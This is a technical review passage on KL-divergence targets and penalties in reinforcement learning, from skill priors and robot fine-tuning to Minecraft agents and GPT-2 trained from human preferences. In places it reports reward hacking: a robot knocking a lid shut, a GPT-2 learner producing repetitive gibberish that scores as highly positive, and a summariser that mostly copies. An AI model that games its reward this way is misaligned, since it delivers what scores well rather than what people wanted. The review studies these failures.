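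A useful policy usually needs to both shift its mean and narrow its spread. With a target of 12 nats, the learner can shift its mean by one standard deviation in every dimension and narrow its spread to about a third of the prior's. With a target of 6 nats, the same shift leaves only 1 nat, enough to narrow the spread to about 70% of the prior's. The learner's choice of skills would then be roughly right on average but vary widely, which is dangerous in a maze where one collision ends the episode.

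### Do harder tasks need a larger target?

Xu and colleagues drew three conclusions from the sweep. The first is that more complex tasks need a higher target, because the best policy for them may differ greatly from the composite prior. They point out that Ant Maze has a higher target than Point Maze.

The sweep is compatible with this but does not establish it, because a single range of targets could suit both tasks. Suppose that every target between 11 and 20 nats worked well in both environments and that lower targets failed. Point Maze would then fail at 6, succeed at 12 and 18, and could still learn badly at 32. Ant Maze would fail at 10, succeed at 20, and could still learn badly at 50. This fits all the reported results. The chosen values of 12 and 20 differ, but tuning each environment separately will often produce different values even when the same wide range works in both.

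Even if Ant Maze does need a higher target, the reason may be its number of priors rather than its complexity. Ant Maze has three priors and Point Maze has two. For equally weighted priors at the same distance from each other, going from two priors to three raises D by a third, from 5 nats to 6.7 in the example with means two standard deviations apart. Some of the increase in the target might only accommodate this extra disagreement between the priors.

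The five-decision example from the first section gives a better argument for the conclusion. Under the same cap per decision, success falls as the number of decisions grows. A ten-decision version would need about 1.5 nats per decision to match the success rate that five decisions reach with 1 nat. So a longer task can need a larger target per decision even when no single decision is harder. Length is only one part of complexity, though, and a long task that closely follows the recordings may need very little divergence. The required divergence depends on the distance between the prior and a successful policy, and a task's apparent difficulty is an unreliable guide to that distance.

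### Too little room

The second conclusion is that a small target forces the learner to stay close to a composite prior that may be unable to solve the task. Another experiment supports this. Xu and colleagues used the composite prior itself as the policy. This policy could still adjust the prior's weights in each state, but it could not depart from the resulting distribution. It did much worse than ASPiRe in both mazes and performed similarly to MCP, an earlier method that multiplies Gaussian policies together with learned weights and acts on the result.

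Good weights are therefore not enough. Xu and colleagues also found that the final learned policies usually had lower entropy than the priors. The priors cover the skills that are sensible in a given state, but the learner still has to find the ones that solve this task and choose them consistently. This fits the arithmetic above, where much of the KL budget goes to making the policy more precise.

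The experiment shows that a divergence of zero from the composite prior is too small. The failures at 6 and 10 nats may have a different cause, because disagreement between the priors could have used up most of the divergence those targets allowed. A larger δ would fix either problem. But if disagreement is the cause, removing a conflicting prior would also help, without loosening the limit in states where the priors agree.

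Xu and colleagues tested the effect of an irrelevant prior by changing Ant Maze so that the robot no longer had to push the box. ASPiRe gave the pushing prior a low weight and still learned well, while equal weights did much worse. When all three priors were useful, equal weights worked nearly as well as learned ones. The learned weights seem to help mainly by limiting the influence of a bad prior.

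The weights can't help when every prior is bad. Because they must add up to 1, the learner is always tied to some combination of the priors, and only δ lets it move away from that combination. *APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026) instead trains several policies built on priors alongside one that has no prior, and in each state it favours whichever has the highest estimated value. The method was given recordings for one goal in a small maze and tested on three other goals. It reached a 100% success rate after about 500,000 steps, while PARROT, a method that always acts through its prior, had a success rate of 0% after 1.5 million.

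PARROT has no divergence target. Its prior is an invertible function, so a learner could in theory undo it completely, but in practice the prior's influence was permanent. When the recordings matched the goal, however, PARROT learned faster than any other method in the comparison, including APC. These results are averages over only three seeds, but the differences are very large.

### Too much room

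Xu and colleagues' third conclusion is that a large target slows learning because the prior guides the learner less. The results at 32 and 50 nats agree with this, and such limits appear to hardly restrict the policy. ASPiRe confines each coordinate of a chosen skill to the range from −2 to 2. If a prior were centred at zero with a standard deviation of 1, the shift of 3.2 standard deviations that 50 nats allows would put the mean outside that range.

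A large target might slow learning in two ways. The learner could drift towards skills that are useless in its current state, which is Xu and colleagues' explanation, or it could become too predictable too early. ASPiRe has no separate entropy bonus, so the divergence penalty also has to keep the policy random. With a target of 32 nats, the learner can narrow its spread to 2.5% of the prior's, and an error in the critic might lead it to do so around a mediocre skill. Learning curves can't distinguish between these explanations. A plot of the policy's entropy during training would help, because early narrowing would appear as a sharp fall before the success rate rose.

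The policy's starting point may also matter. SPiRL starts the policy as a copy of its prior. ASPiRe has no single prior to copy, and its published algorithm includes no such step. If a new policy started 30 nats from the priors, a target of 12 would pull it towards them but a target of 32 would not, so a learner with the higher target might never receive the priors' guidance.

In a later paper, *Skill-Critic*, Hao, Weaver and colleagues (2023) let a learner modify the skills themselves, with a second target for how far each action could diverge from the one the original skill would produce. In a maze with diagonal passages, the reward rose with every increase in this target that they tried. The measured divergence stayed low for roughly the first 200,000 steps before converging to the target, and they suggest that the starting value of α may need tuning too.

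Hao and colleagues' learner had already spent a million steps choosing among fixed skills before it began to modify them. SPiRL, which only ever chooses among fixed skills, reached the goal in this maze by a slow, jagged route. The learner therefore needed to modify the skills mainly to make the route faster, and weak guidance could do it less harm. In ASPiRe the same target applied while the learner was still looking for its first reward. This supports the view that a large target does most of its harm early in training, although Hao and colleagues used only three seeds and may not have tried a target large enough to do harm.

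### Why 12 nats is not twelve times SPiRL's limit

Pertsch and colleagues used a target of 1 nat in their maze, and Xu and colleagues used 12 in theirs. The two targets are not comparable, even though both learners choose a point in ten dimensions that decodes to ten actions. This is mainly because the distance a learner can move for a given number of nats is proportional to the prior's spread.

A target of 12 nats allows a shift about 3.5 times as large as a target of 1, measured in the prior's standard deviations. If ASPiRe's priors were 3.5 times as narrow as SPiRL's, the two targets would allow about the same movement through the embedding. ASPiRe's priors are probably narrower, because each covers a single kind of behaviour, while SPiRL's prior covers everything in its recordings.

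The embeddings also differ, because the penalty that keeps them close to a standard Gaussian had a weight of 0.01 for SPiRL's maze skills and 0.0001 in ASPiRe. A weaker penalty lets the encoder give each skill a narrower distribution, which the priors learn to match. Unlike SPiRL's target, ASPiRe's also has to allow for disagreement between priors. The tasks differ too, since SPiRL's maze kept the same start and goal throughout training.

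Hao and colleagues measured the effect of the prior's width. Their prior over actions is a Gaussian centred on the original skill's action, with a standard deviation the researcher chooses. They tried standard deviations with natural logarithms of −5, −3 and −1. The narrowest prior held the learner back, the widest let it forget the original skills, and the middle one worked well. Moving one coordinate of an action by 0.1 adds about 110 nats to the KL divergence under the narrowest prior, 2 under the middle one and 0.04 under the widest, so the same target would allow a different amount of movement under each.

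Targets also vary between projects that use nearly the same method. *Skill-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set a target of 1 nat for a maze task and 2 nats for a kitchen task, and applied the same settings to the SPiRL learners it used for comparison. Pertsch and colleagues had used 5 nats for their kitchen task.

This makes it harder to interpret ASPiRe's advantage over SPiRL. In the main comparison, with eight seeds, SPiRL learned more slowly than ASPiRe and reached lower success rates. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to SPiRL's single averaged prior. But they list targets only for ASPiRe, and a SPiRL learner with an unsuitable δ would also have done badly. Their experiments with single priors are better evidence that combining priors helps. In Ant Maze, the learner failed with only the navigation prior or only the avoidance prior. With only the pushing prior, it did fairly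 well but could not complete the arrangements that required travelling through the maze.

### A sweep in which the target hardly mattered

In the maze experiments by Wilcoxson and colleagues, by contrast, targets from 5 to 50 nats made little difference to the KL version of their method, SUPE, and the version with an entropy bonus finished higher. Starting α at 0.1, 1 or 100 also made little difference. They did not test a learner with neither the KL term nor the entropy bonus, so the results don't show that a learner can do without regularisation.

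Some of the conflict with ASPiRe may arise because the targets are set per skill, and SUPE's skills last four steps while ASPiRe's last ten. SUPE's lowest target works out to 1.25 nats per step, slightly more than the 1 nat per step at which ASPiRe failed in Ant Maze. SUPE also had a single prior, so none of its KL budget was used up by disagreement between priors. Wilcoxson and colleagues may never have tried a target small enough to cause the failure that Xu and colleagues saw.

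The same explanation does not work for large targets. SUPE's highest target was 50 nats, or 12.5 per step, and ASPiRe already learned inefficiently at 5 per step. In SUPE's eight-dimensional embedding, 50 nats allow a shift of 3.5 standard deviations in every dimension, so that learner had hardly any guidance from its prior either. Yet it did about as well as SUPE's learner with a target of 5 nats.

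The novelty bonus still guided its exploration, and half of every training batch came from the old recordings, so the critic kept learning about recorded behaviour whatever the policy did. ASPiRe discards its recordings after training the priors, and apart from the rare rewards, only the divergence penalty guides its exploration. A learner with several sources of guidance can probably tolerate a poor choice of δ much better than one with a single source.

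Wilcoxson and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by combining the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Training became unstable, and the two coefficients were difficult to tune together. The KL penalty favours policies close to the skill prior, while the entropy bonus favours policies close to the uniform policy. A policy cannot be close to both where the prior is very narrow, as it was at some states in their kitchen environment.

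## Robots and game agents that start from demonstrations or trained skills

The skill priors in SPiRL and ASPiRe suggest sensible next movements, but they rarely finish a new task on their own. In other projects, the reference is a complete policy that can already do the task some of the time, or at least the first part of it. This policy may have been trained by imitating people or in an earlier round of training. Most of these projects fix a penalty coefficient instead of a target divergence, and several have tested training without the penalty.

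### Robot assembly

*SPIRE* (Zhou, Garg and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated robot arm to assemble objects. A conventional planning program moves the arm and grasps the parts, then hands control to a learned policy for steps that need careful contact, such as an insertion. This policy first learns by supervised training to copy the actions in 200 human demonstrations per task, a method called behavioural cloning. Reinforcement learning then improves it, using a reward of 1 for completing the step and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty of α KL(π‖π_BC), where π is the policy being trained and π_BC is the cloned policy.

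Zhou and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it on two tasks. In Three Piece, the robot inserts one piece into a base and places another on top. In Tool Hang, it assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it. The table gives average success rates over five seeds.

| Task | Cloned policy | After reinforcement learning with the penalty | After reinforcement learning without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
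| Three Piece | 63.6% | 84.0% | 17.6% |
| Tool Hang | 9.2% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

The learners without a penalty also started from the cloned policy but ended up performing far worse than it. Zhou and colleagues report that these learners moved away from the cloned policy immediately and never returned to it.

The 17.6% success rate on Three Piece has a standard deviation of 39.4 points across five seeds, which is only possible if one run succeeded 88% of the time and the other four never did. A learner can evidently do well without a penalty if it gets through the early period, but most do not get through it.

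The penalty doesn't always work either. Elsewhere the SPIRE paper gives an average of 54% for Tool Hang with the penalty, because two of the five runs ended at 0% and 6%. The order in which parts of the task were introduced had a large effect on consistency, and it may have differed between the two sets of runs. In one failed run, an unusually strong update signal pulled the policy away from the clone early in training, and the penalty was too weak to stop it. Zhou and colleagues do not state their value of α, but they suggest an adaptive weight. A target divergence would provide one, although a controller that adjusts the weight slowly might still react too late.

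The penalty also preserved behaviour that the reward did not measure. In a coffee machine task, a learner with no demonstrations closed the lid by knocking the machine with its arm, which could damage a real one. SPIRE's learner closed the lid with its fingers, as people had done in the demonstrations, but it was slower, taking 38 steps on average compared with 15.

### Drone volleyball

A reference policy can come from trained skills rather than from people. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of three simulated drones to play volleyball against each other. Each drone first learned skills such as passing, setting and attacking, each with its own detailed rewards. A team strategy then learned which skill each drone should use.

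In the last stage, the skills kept training on game results. The drones act 50 times a second, but rewards now came only when a team hit the ball or a rally ended. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty on each skill's KL divergence from its earlier version and tried three coefficients, with three seeds each. They measured how often the new team beat a frozen copy of the old one.

| Penalty coefficient | Win rate against the old team |
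|---|---|
| 0.01 | Collapsed rapidly |
| 0.0001 | Above 50% at the best checkpoints |
| 0 | Just above zero |

The old team would win about half its games against itself, so training with no penalty, or with the largest one, was worse than not training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure with no penalty to rare rewards, which slow learning. But slow learning alone would leave the win rate near 50%, so the drones must also have lost skills they already had.

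The collapse at 0.01 is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drones imitated their old behaviour too rigidly and that errors accumulated, but a perfect imitation would again win about half the time. Part of the problem may be that the penalty accumulates for as long as play continues, so a drone that has already diverged a little can reduce it by losing quickly, although the experiment does not test this. A rally can last 15 seconds, or 750 actions. With a divergence of 1 nat per action, the penalty over a rally of that length totals 7.5 units of reward at a coefficient of 0.01 and 0.075 at 0.0001.

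At 0.0001, the drones could still learn new behaviour. The drone that normally sets the ball for a teammate learned to send it straight over the net, a surprise shot that no one had designed a reward for. By the end of the stage, the new team beat the old one in 71.5% of games.

### Minecraft

Three years earlier, OpenAI had used a similar penalty on a much larger scale in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). The team first trained a policy to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. The videos do not show which keys the players pressed, so a second model, trained on recordings from paid players, inferred them. The team then trained the policy to imitate videos about the start of the game, and finally used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. That requires a long chain of items, including planks, stone tools,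 smelted iron and diamonds. Each item earned a reward, but thousands of actions could separate one reward from the next.

A policy that started from random weights earned almost no reward. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even when the player is facing a tree, and an entropy bonus does not make such a sequence more likely. Baker and colleagues therefore replaced the bonus, as SPiRL does, with a KL term towards the pretrained policy, so that the agent would explore like a human player instead of pressing keys at random.

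With this term, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the same four items it could obtain before reinforcement learning.

The comparison is imperfect because each result comes from a single run and the learning rates differed. The run without the KL term used a rate about one seventh as large, the best of five that Baker and colleagues tried for it. At the standard rate, the agent trained without the KL term did not even learn to collect logs. Baker and colleagues suspect that the KL term makes a higher rate safe by preventing large changes early in training.

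Their formula, KL(π_ref‖π), puts the pretrained policy first, whereas SPIRE and the volleyball experiment put it second. Putting it first suits the aim of keeping skills available, because it heavily penalises dropping actions that the reference often takes.

A KL term can preserve only skills the reference policy already has. When Baker and colleagues used a KL term but skipped the extra training to imitate early play, the agent learned to make furnaces but never to smelt iron. They think the pretrained policy was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had everything it needed. Adding that training to the reference policy solved the problem.

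### How rare rewards destroy existing skills

When rewards are rare, most batches of experience contain little evidence about which policy changes help. The learner still updates its policy, using a critic whose estimates have little data behind them, so it drifts towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. Frequent rewards would expose this mistake in the next batch, but here the mistake makes the next reward even less likely.

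Small changes can do this. Suppose a task needs 20 correct decisions and the cloned policy gets each one right 89% of the time, so it succeeds in about 10% of attempts. If drift lowers the 89% to 80%, the success rate falls to about 1%, although the total divergence is less than 0.7 nats. With about a tenth as many successes to learn from, the learner has even less information for correcting the drift.

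The penalty gives a signal at every step, even when there is no reward, so later updates tend to undo changes that bring no benefit.

Skills can also disappear in situations that the learner has not yet reached. A neural network uses the same weights everywhere, so practice at chopping trees can change what it would do at a furnace. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, identify this as a common cause of failure. In the dungeon game NetHack, they used standard methods for retaining knowledge to raise the best neural-network score from 5,000 to over 10,000 points. As in SPiRL's maze, a KL penalty cannot check behaviour in places the learner has not visited. It probably still helps, because a network that changes less in familiar situations is likely to change less elsewhere.

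Controlling the critic may not be enough to keep performance from collapsing. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that had learned from recordings and then had to continue learning without them. Penalising the critic for moving away from its pretrained estimates slowed its changes, but performance still collapsed early in training, so they turned to limiting the policy itself.

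Some methods use alternatives to a KL penalty. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a method that uses demonstrations to learn a reward under which the pretrained policy starts out optimal. The policy therefore can't gain reward by moving away in the first updates, and the method avoids the usual initial drop in performance. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that a robot navigation policy improved when its KL penalty was removed. Clipping still limited each update, and many of the network's layers were frozen. The pretraining data also contained few examples of some obstacle layouts, so the reference policy was a poor guide to them.

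### Letting the penalty decay

The danger is greatest early in training, so the penalty can shrink later, which lets the learner succeed more often. In the first section's single-decision example, halving β from one third to one sixth raises the chance of a correct choice from 69% to 98%. The chance of getting five such decisions right in a row rises from 16% to about 90%.

Baker and colleagues found that a high KL coefficient kept the Minecraft agent from maximising the reward, while a low one did not protect its skills. They therefore started at 0.2 and multiplied the coefficient by 0.9995 after each iteration, which halves it about every 1,400 iterations. By the time the run without a KL term had stalled, the coefficient in the main run was still about 87% of its starting value. After the full 4,000 iterations it was about 0.027. The schedule therefore gave strong protection while the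 agent's skills were most at risk, and the coefficient never reached zero. Baker and colleagues do not compare this schedule with a constant coefficient.

Cho and colleagues compare no penalty, a constant penalty and a decaying penalty on three simulated robot tasks. Their method, ANCHOR, lowers the penalty coefficient linearly to zero and then continues training without a penalty. Learners with no penalty had large early collapses in performance. A constant penalty reduced the collapses but could limit final performance, especially when the pretrained policy was not already strong. The decaying penalty most consistently combined a stable start with good final performance.

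They also derive a bound on regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy:

regret ≤ T₁Δ + C Σ√δ_t + R(T₂)

T₁ is the number of steps with the penalty, Δ is the performance gap between the best policy and the pretrained one, and δ_t is the divergence allowed at step t. C is a constant that depends on the task, and R(T₂) is the regret during the T₂ steps after the penalty ends. In the first term, each step near the reference loses about Δ, so a weak reference calls for a short penalty phase. The bound does not prove that a penalty helps. Its first two terms only add to the bound, so the benefit has to come from a smaller R(T₂), because the learner enters the second phase with a better critic and its skills intact.

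The reference policy mattered in the experiments by Cho and colleagues. The penalty prevented much larger collapses when they started from policies with higher success rates, and made less difference when the starting policies were weak. On one task where the pretrained policy almost never succeeded, they set the penalty coefficient to zero from the start. On two other difficult tasks, the method did not improve on the pretrained policy.

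Results from language models also favour shrinking the penalty over keeping it constant. *KDRL* (2025) found that training worked better when a penalty for diverging from a teacher model shrank over time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a decaying penalty worked better than a fixed one but did worse than periodically renewing the reference policy.

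When a schedule is based on time, a seed that takes much longer than others to find a reward loses its protection before it has learned anything. *EaDex* (2026) ties the change to progress instead. It rewards simulated robot hands for imitating people, and lowers the weights on these rewards only when the hands' average reward for making suitable contact with objects meets set conditions. The same rule could control a KL penalty, though *EaDex* applies it to imitation rewards.

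Decaying the penalty also removes any protection it gave against a flawed reward. SPIRE's reward depends only on whether the coffee machine's lid is closed, so a learner whose penalty faded to zero might eventually start knocking it shut because that is faster. A penalty that never reaches zero reduces this risk but also lowers the measured reward somewhat.

Some tasks do not need a looser limit. In *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026), a small budget was a reliable default on most of ten sets of tasks, although one puzzle needed a larger one. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) used a constant penalty coefficient of 0.3 in Minecraft. Its agent, Dreamer 4, practised only inside a learned simulation of the game and was the first to obtain diamonds without any practice in the real one. A lasting penalty makes particular sense there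 because a simulation learned from recordings is likely to be least accurate for behaviour that the recordings do not contain. Dreamer 4's learning rule uses only the sign of each advantage, so the same coefficient can work for tasks with different reward scales.

### A reference that keeps learning

Improving the reference can also stop an old one from holding the learner back. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, do this with a planner. Before each action, the planner uses a learned model of the world to simulate 512 short sequences of actions and shifts towards the ones that score best. A learned policy proposes 24 of these sequences, so a better policy gives the planner better options.

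If this policy only maximises the critic's estimates, it can learn to prefer actions that the planner never takes. The critic has little training data on those actions, so its estimates for them may be badly wrong. PO-MPC therefore trains a second network, the adaptive prior π_p, to imitate the planner and uses it as the reference. The policy maximises estimated value minus λ KL(π‖π_p), where λ takes the place of β. The policy improves the planner, whose choices are then used to retrain the prior.

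Setting λ to zero gives an existing method, TD-MPC2. Using only the KL term, without directly maximising value, gives another, BMPC. Serra-Gomez and colleagues compared both with three intermediate settings on simulated humanoids and dogs. Each score below is the mean of the middle half of the results, with five runs per task.

| Setting | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (TD-MPC2) | 886 | 255 |
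| λ = 0.1 | 940 | 532 |
| λ = 1 | 939 | 723 |
| λ = 9 | 938 | 744 |
| KL term only (BMPC) | 936 | 590 |

On the first group of tasks, every use of the planner as a reference worked about equally well. On HumanoidBench, where the robots have more joints to control, λ = 1 and λ = 9 did best. The 95% intervals are wide (438 to 912 for λ = 9 and 261 to 868 for BMPC), but the difference is clear on some individual tasks. On one balancing task, λ = 9 scored 690, compared with 87 for BMPC and 66 for TD-MPC2.

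These values of λ transfer between tasks more easily than most penalty coefficients, because PO-MPC divides both the value estimates and the divergence by a running measure of their range. Setting λ to 1 gives the two terms roughly equal weight whatever the units of reward. Serra-Gomez and colleagues still found that λ needed tuning, and they suggest learning it during training, as SAC does with its entropy coefficient.

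The separate prior network also smooths out differences among the stored plans, which come from many earlier versions of the planner and can contain different actions for the same situation. The KL term was larger and varied more when the policy was compared directly with these plans than when it was compared with the learned prior. On average, performance with the prior was at least as good.

The order of the distributions in the KL divergence used to train the prior on the planner's output also affects exploration. Putting the planner's distribution first makes the prior cover all the stored plans. This helped a robot find a way to climb stairs but hurt in the balancing task, which needs precise movements. Putting the prior first makes it favour one kind of plan, and this had the opposite effect.

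Unlike the cloned policies in SPIRE and Minecraft, the adaptive prior usually performs better than the learner, because the planner searches for better actions than the policy would choose alone. Staying close to the prior can therefore speed up improvement. But the prior moves as the planner improves, so the penalty does not limit the total distance from the starting policy. The penalty also cannot protect against a flawed reward, since the planner and the policy optimise the same reward.

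## GPT-2 fine-tuned to a divergence of 6 or 10 nats

Judging whether a passage of fiction is cheerful takes more than the kind of simple check that can reward a robot for closing a lid. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI asked people which of several passages they preferred, turned the answers into a reward, and used it to train GPT-2, a language model the company had released that year. During training they steered the model to a chosen divergence from its starting point, 6 nats in one task and 10 in another. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes their paper as the first to apply this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models.

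### A reward learned from comparisons

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave GPT-2 short excerpts from books and had it write the next 24 tokens. For each excerpt, a paid labeller read four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one in the sentiment task, or the one with the most vivid physical detail in the descriptiveness task. An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

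These choices train a reward model, which is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an excerpt x and a continuation y. It predicts that a labeller will pick continuation b with probability

exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))

Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices more probable. If one continuation scores 1 and the other three score 0, the predicted chance that a labeller picks it is 48%.

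Adding a constant to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so Ziegler and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They rescaled the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's continuations. This makes the penalty coefficient β easier to interpret than in most projects. It is the number of standard deviations of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

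The reward model then scores continuations in place of the labellers while PPO trains the policy. In the main style experiments, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a reward model that scored two million continuations.

### The penalised reward

PPO did not maximise r itself. It maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where π is the learner and ρ is the reference policy. The logarithm averages out to the KL divergence, but for a single continuation it can have either sign. If β is 0.1 and the learner is 20 times as likely as the reference to write a continuation, the penalty is 0.3. If the learner is less likely than the reference to write it, the penalty becomes a small bonus.

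Ziegler and colleagues made their reference policy by training GPT-2 further on books and then applying a temperature of 0.7, which raises every token's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results. A token that was a thousand times less likely than another becomes about 19,000 times less likely. Unusual words therefore add more to the divergence, so a policy limited to 10 nats can use fewer of them than it could without the temperature change.

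Ziegler and colleagues give the KL term three jobs:

- It acts as an entropy bonus. The part −β ln π(y|x) is larger for texts that the learner seldom writes, which discourages it from repeating one favourite continuation.
- It keeps the learner near the texts on which the reward model is reliable. Unless researchers collect new comparisons during training, labellers have only ever judged texts from the reference.
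- In the style tasks, it supplies part of the goal. The labellers judged style, and the KL term had to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

An experiment without the penalty shows that an entropy bonus alone can't do everything the penalty does. The experiment replaced human choices with a mock reward, the log odds that a text is positive according to a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. With neither the penalty nor the bonus, the learner gave the same continuation to every excerpt shown, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". A second learner had an entropy bonus that targeted 30 nats. Its outputs varied more but were still gibberish. Both learners scored about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance under the classifier that the text is positive.

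An entropy bonus pulls the learner towards the uniform policy, as it did in the robot experiments. A uniform policy over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens produces nonsense. Only the ln ρ(y|x) term of the penalty favours English sentences.

### A controller that aims for a target

Training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. This made experiments hard to compare, because a learner can usually raise its reward by moving further from the reference. One reward model might appear better than another only because its run happened to drift further. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target and let β adjust:

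e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β (1 + 0.1 e)

The clip replaces any error beyond ±0.2 with the nearest limit, and 0.1 is the controller's gain. If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, the relative error is 0.5, which the clip cuts to 0.2, so β grows by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β takes about 35 updates to double. At 11 nats the error is 0.1 and β grows by 1% per update. Between 8 and 12 nats the change in β is proportional to the error. Outside that range β changes by 2% per update however large the error is, so one strange batch can't change the penalty much.

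The changes still add up quickly. A run of two million continuations, with one update per batch of 1,024, has about 1,950 updates, and β can grow tenfold in 116 of them. As in SPiRL, the divergence starts at zero, so at first β falls by 2% at every update. If the divergence took 100 updates to reach 8 nats, β would have fallen to 13% of its starting value by then, and the divergence could easily overshoot its target before β recovered.

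SPiRL's rule for α looks similar but uses the target as a ceiling, whereas Ziegler and colleagues wanted a set point. With a target of 10 nats, their controller responds as strongly to a run at 4 nats as to one at 16.

Neither rule rewards the learner for diverging, because neither coefficient can become negative. But the learner can usually raise its sentiment score a little more, so in this task a weaker penalty is normally enough to bring the divergence up to the target.

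The two rules also differ in how quickly they raise a coefficient that has fallen too low. SPiRL adds to α, which can rise from zero as soon as the divergence passes the limit. The GPT-2 controller multiplies β, so if β has fallen to a thousandth of the required value, it takes about 350 updates to return. Lambert traces the idea of an adjustable β to PPO's adaptive penalty and notes that later work on constrained reinforcement learning borrowed more complex controllers from engineering.

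### What the targets allowed

Ziegler and colleagues used three targets, each for a whole 24-token continuation. The last column shows how rare a kind of continuation could be under the reference if the learner used the entire target divergence to write only that kind.

| Task | Source of the reward | Target | Average per token | Rarity under the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock sentiment | Review classifier | 8 nats | 0.33 nats | 1 in 3,000 |
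| Descriptiveness | Human comparisons | 6 nats | 0.25 nats | 1 in 400 |
| Sentiment | Human comparisons | 10 nats | 0.42 nats | 1 in 22,000 |

Limits of 6 or 10 nats are much tighter than the 100 nats that SPiRL allowed over a whole attempt. But GPT-2 already wrote fluently, and fine-tuning only had to change its tone. Cheerful or vivid continuations are not rare in fiction, so a few nats can make them the norm.

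As in SPiRL, the target applies only on average, so the learner can diverge little from the reference on a wedding scene, where the reference is already cheerful, and more on a scene at a police station. In the human-preference tasks, part of the divergence also came from punctuation. A continuation received a fixed reward of −1 if it had no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens. If half of the reference's continuations had one there, always including it would account for 0.7 nats.

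Ziegler and colleagues do not explain why sentiment had a higher target than descriptiveness.

### Reward against divergence

The mock reward let Ziegler and colleagues compare PPO with the best achievable result. The optimal policy has the exponential form derived in the first section, so they estimated its reward by sampling many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/β). They plotted reward against KL divergence for this optimum and for learners trained with PPO, using a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

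After two million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, the PPO learners earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. A target therefore fixes how far a learner moves but not how much reward it gains by moving. Some of an undertrained learner's 8 nats come from changes in wording that don't improve sentiment, and that share can differ between two runs at the same divergence.

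The comparison works only at modest divergences, because estimating the optimum at 10 nats requires sampling continuations that the reference may write once in 22,000 attempts. At 20 nats, they may appear once in 485 million. The PPO learners continued to gain reward beyond the range in which Ziegler and colleagues could feasibly estimate the optimum, but their text became less natural.

The mock task also served as a separate test of the reward model. A simulated labeller always chose the continuation that the classifier scored highest. With a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices and a target of 8 nats, learners scored nearly as well on the classifier as learners rewarded directly with its score.

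### What people preferred

For the tasks with real labellers, Ziegler and colleagues compared models on 1,024 new excerpts and took the majority vote of three people on each. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the models in the table used 5,000 comparisons, all between continuations written by the reference policy.

| Comparison | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the reference | 88% | 86% |
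| Preferred to a model trained on the review classifier | 77% | not applicable |
| Preferred to a model trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |
| Preferred to a model whose labellers also judged its own outputs during training | 50% | 48% |

The last row suggests that 6 and 10 nats were small enough to keep the reward model useful in these tasks, which is the second purpose of the KL term. If the learner had moved beyond the texts that the reward model could score accurately, fresh comparisons of the learner's own outputs should have helped, but they didn't.

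The human evaluations tested only one target per task, so they do not show whether 6 and 10 nats were the best targets. The evaluators also came from the same company as the labellers whose choices trained the reward models, so that group's habits could have favoured the fine-tuned models. Individual judgments were noisy. In the sentiment task, two labellers agreed on the best of four continuations only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 62% for two of the researchers. But the wins over the reference are too large for this noise to explain.

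### Summaries at a fixed price

For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues went back to a fixed β, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and they give no reason for the change. With the reward rescaled, a gain of one standard deviation could offset the penalty for 10 nats of divergence on news and 33 on Reddit. The summaries could be up to 75 tokens long, about three times the length of the story continuations.

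In these tasks, fresh comparisons did help. About 65% of the time, evaluators preferred the model trained with them to one trained only on comparisons of the reference's summaries. They also preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying because the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Evaluators slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences, to the model's summaries.

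Copying kept the summaries accurate, and labellers could check copied text quickly. The KL penalty did little to discourage copying, probably because it adds few nats of divergence. The reference already copied sometimes, and once a language model has repeated several words of a sentence, it gives a high probability to the rest.

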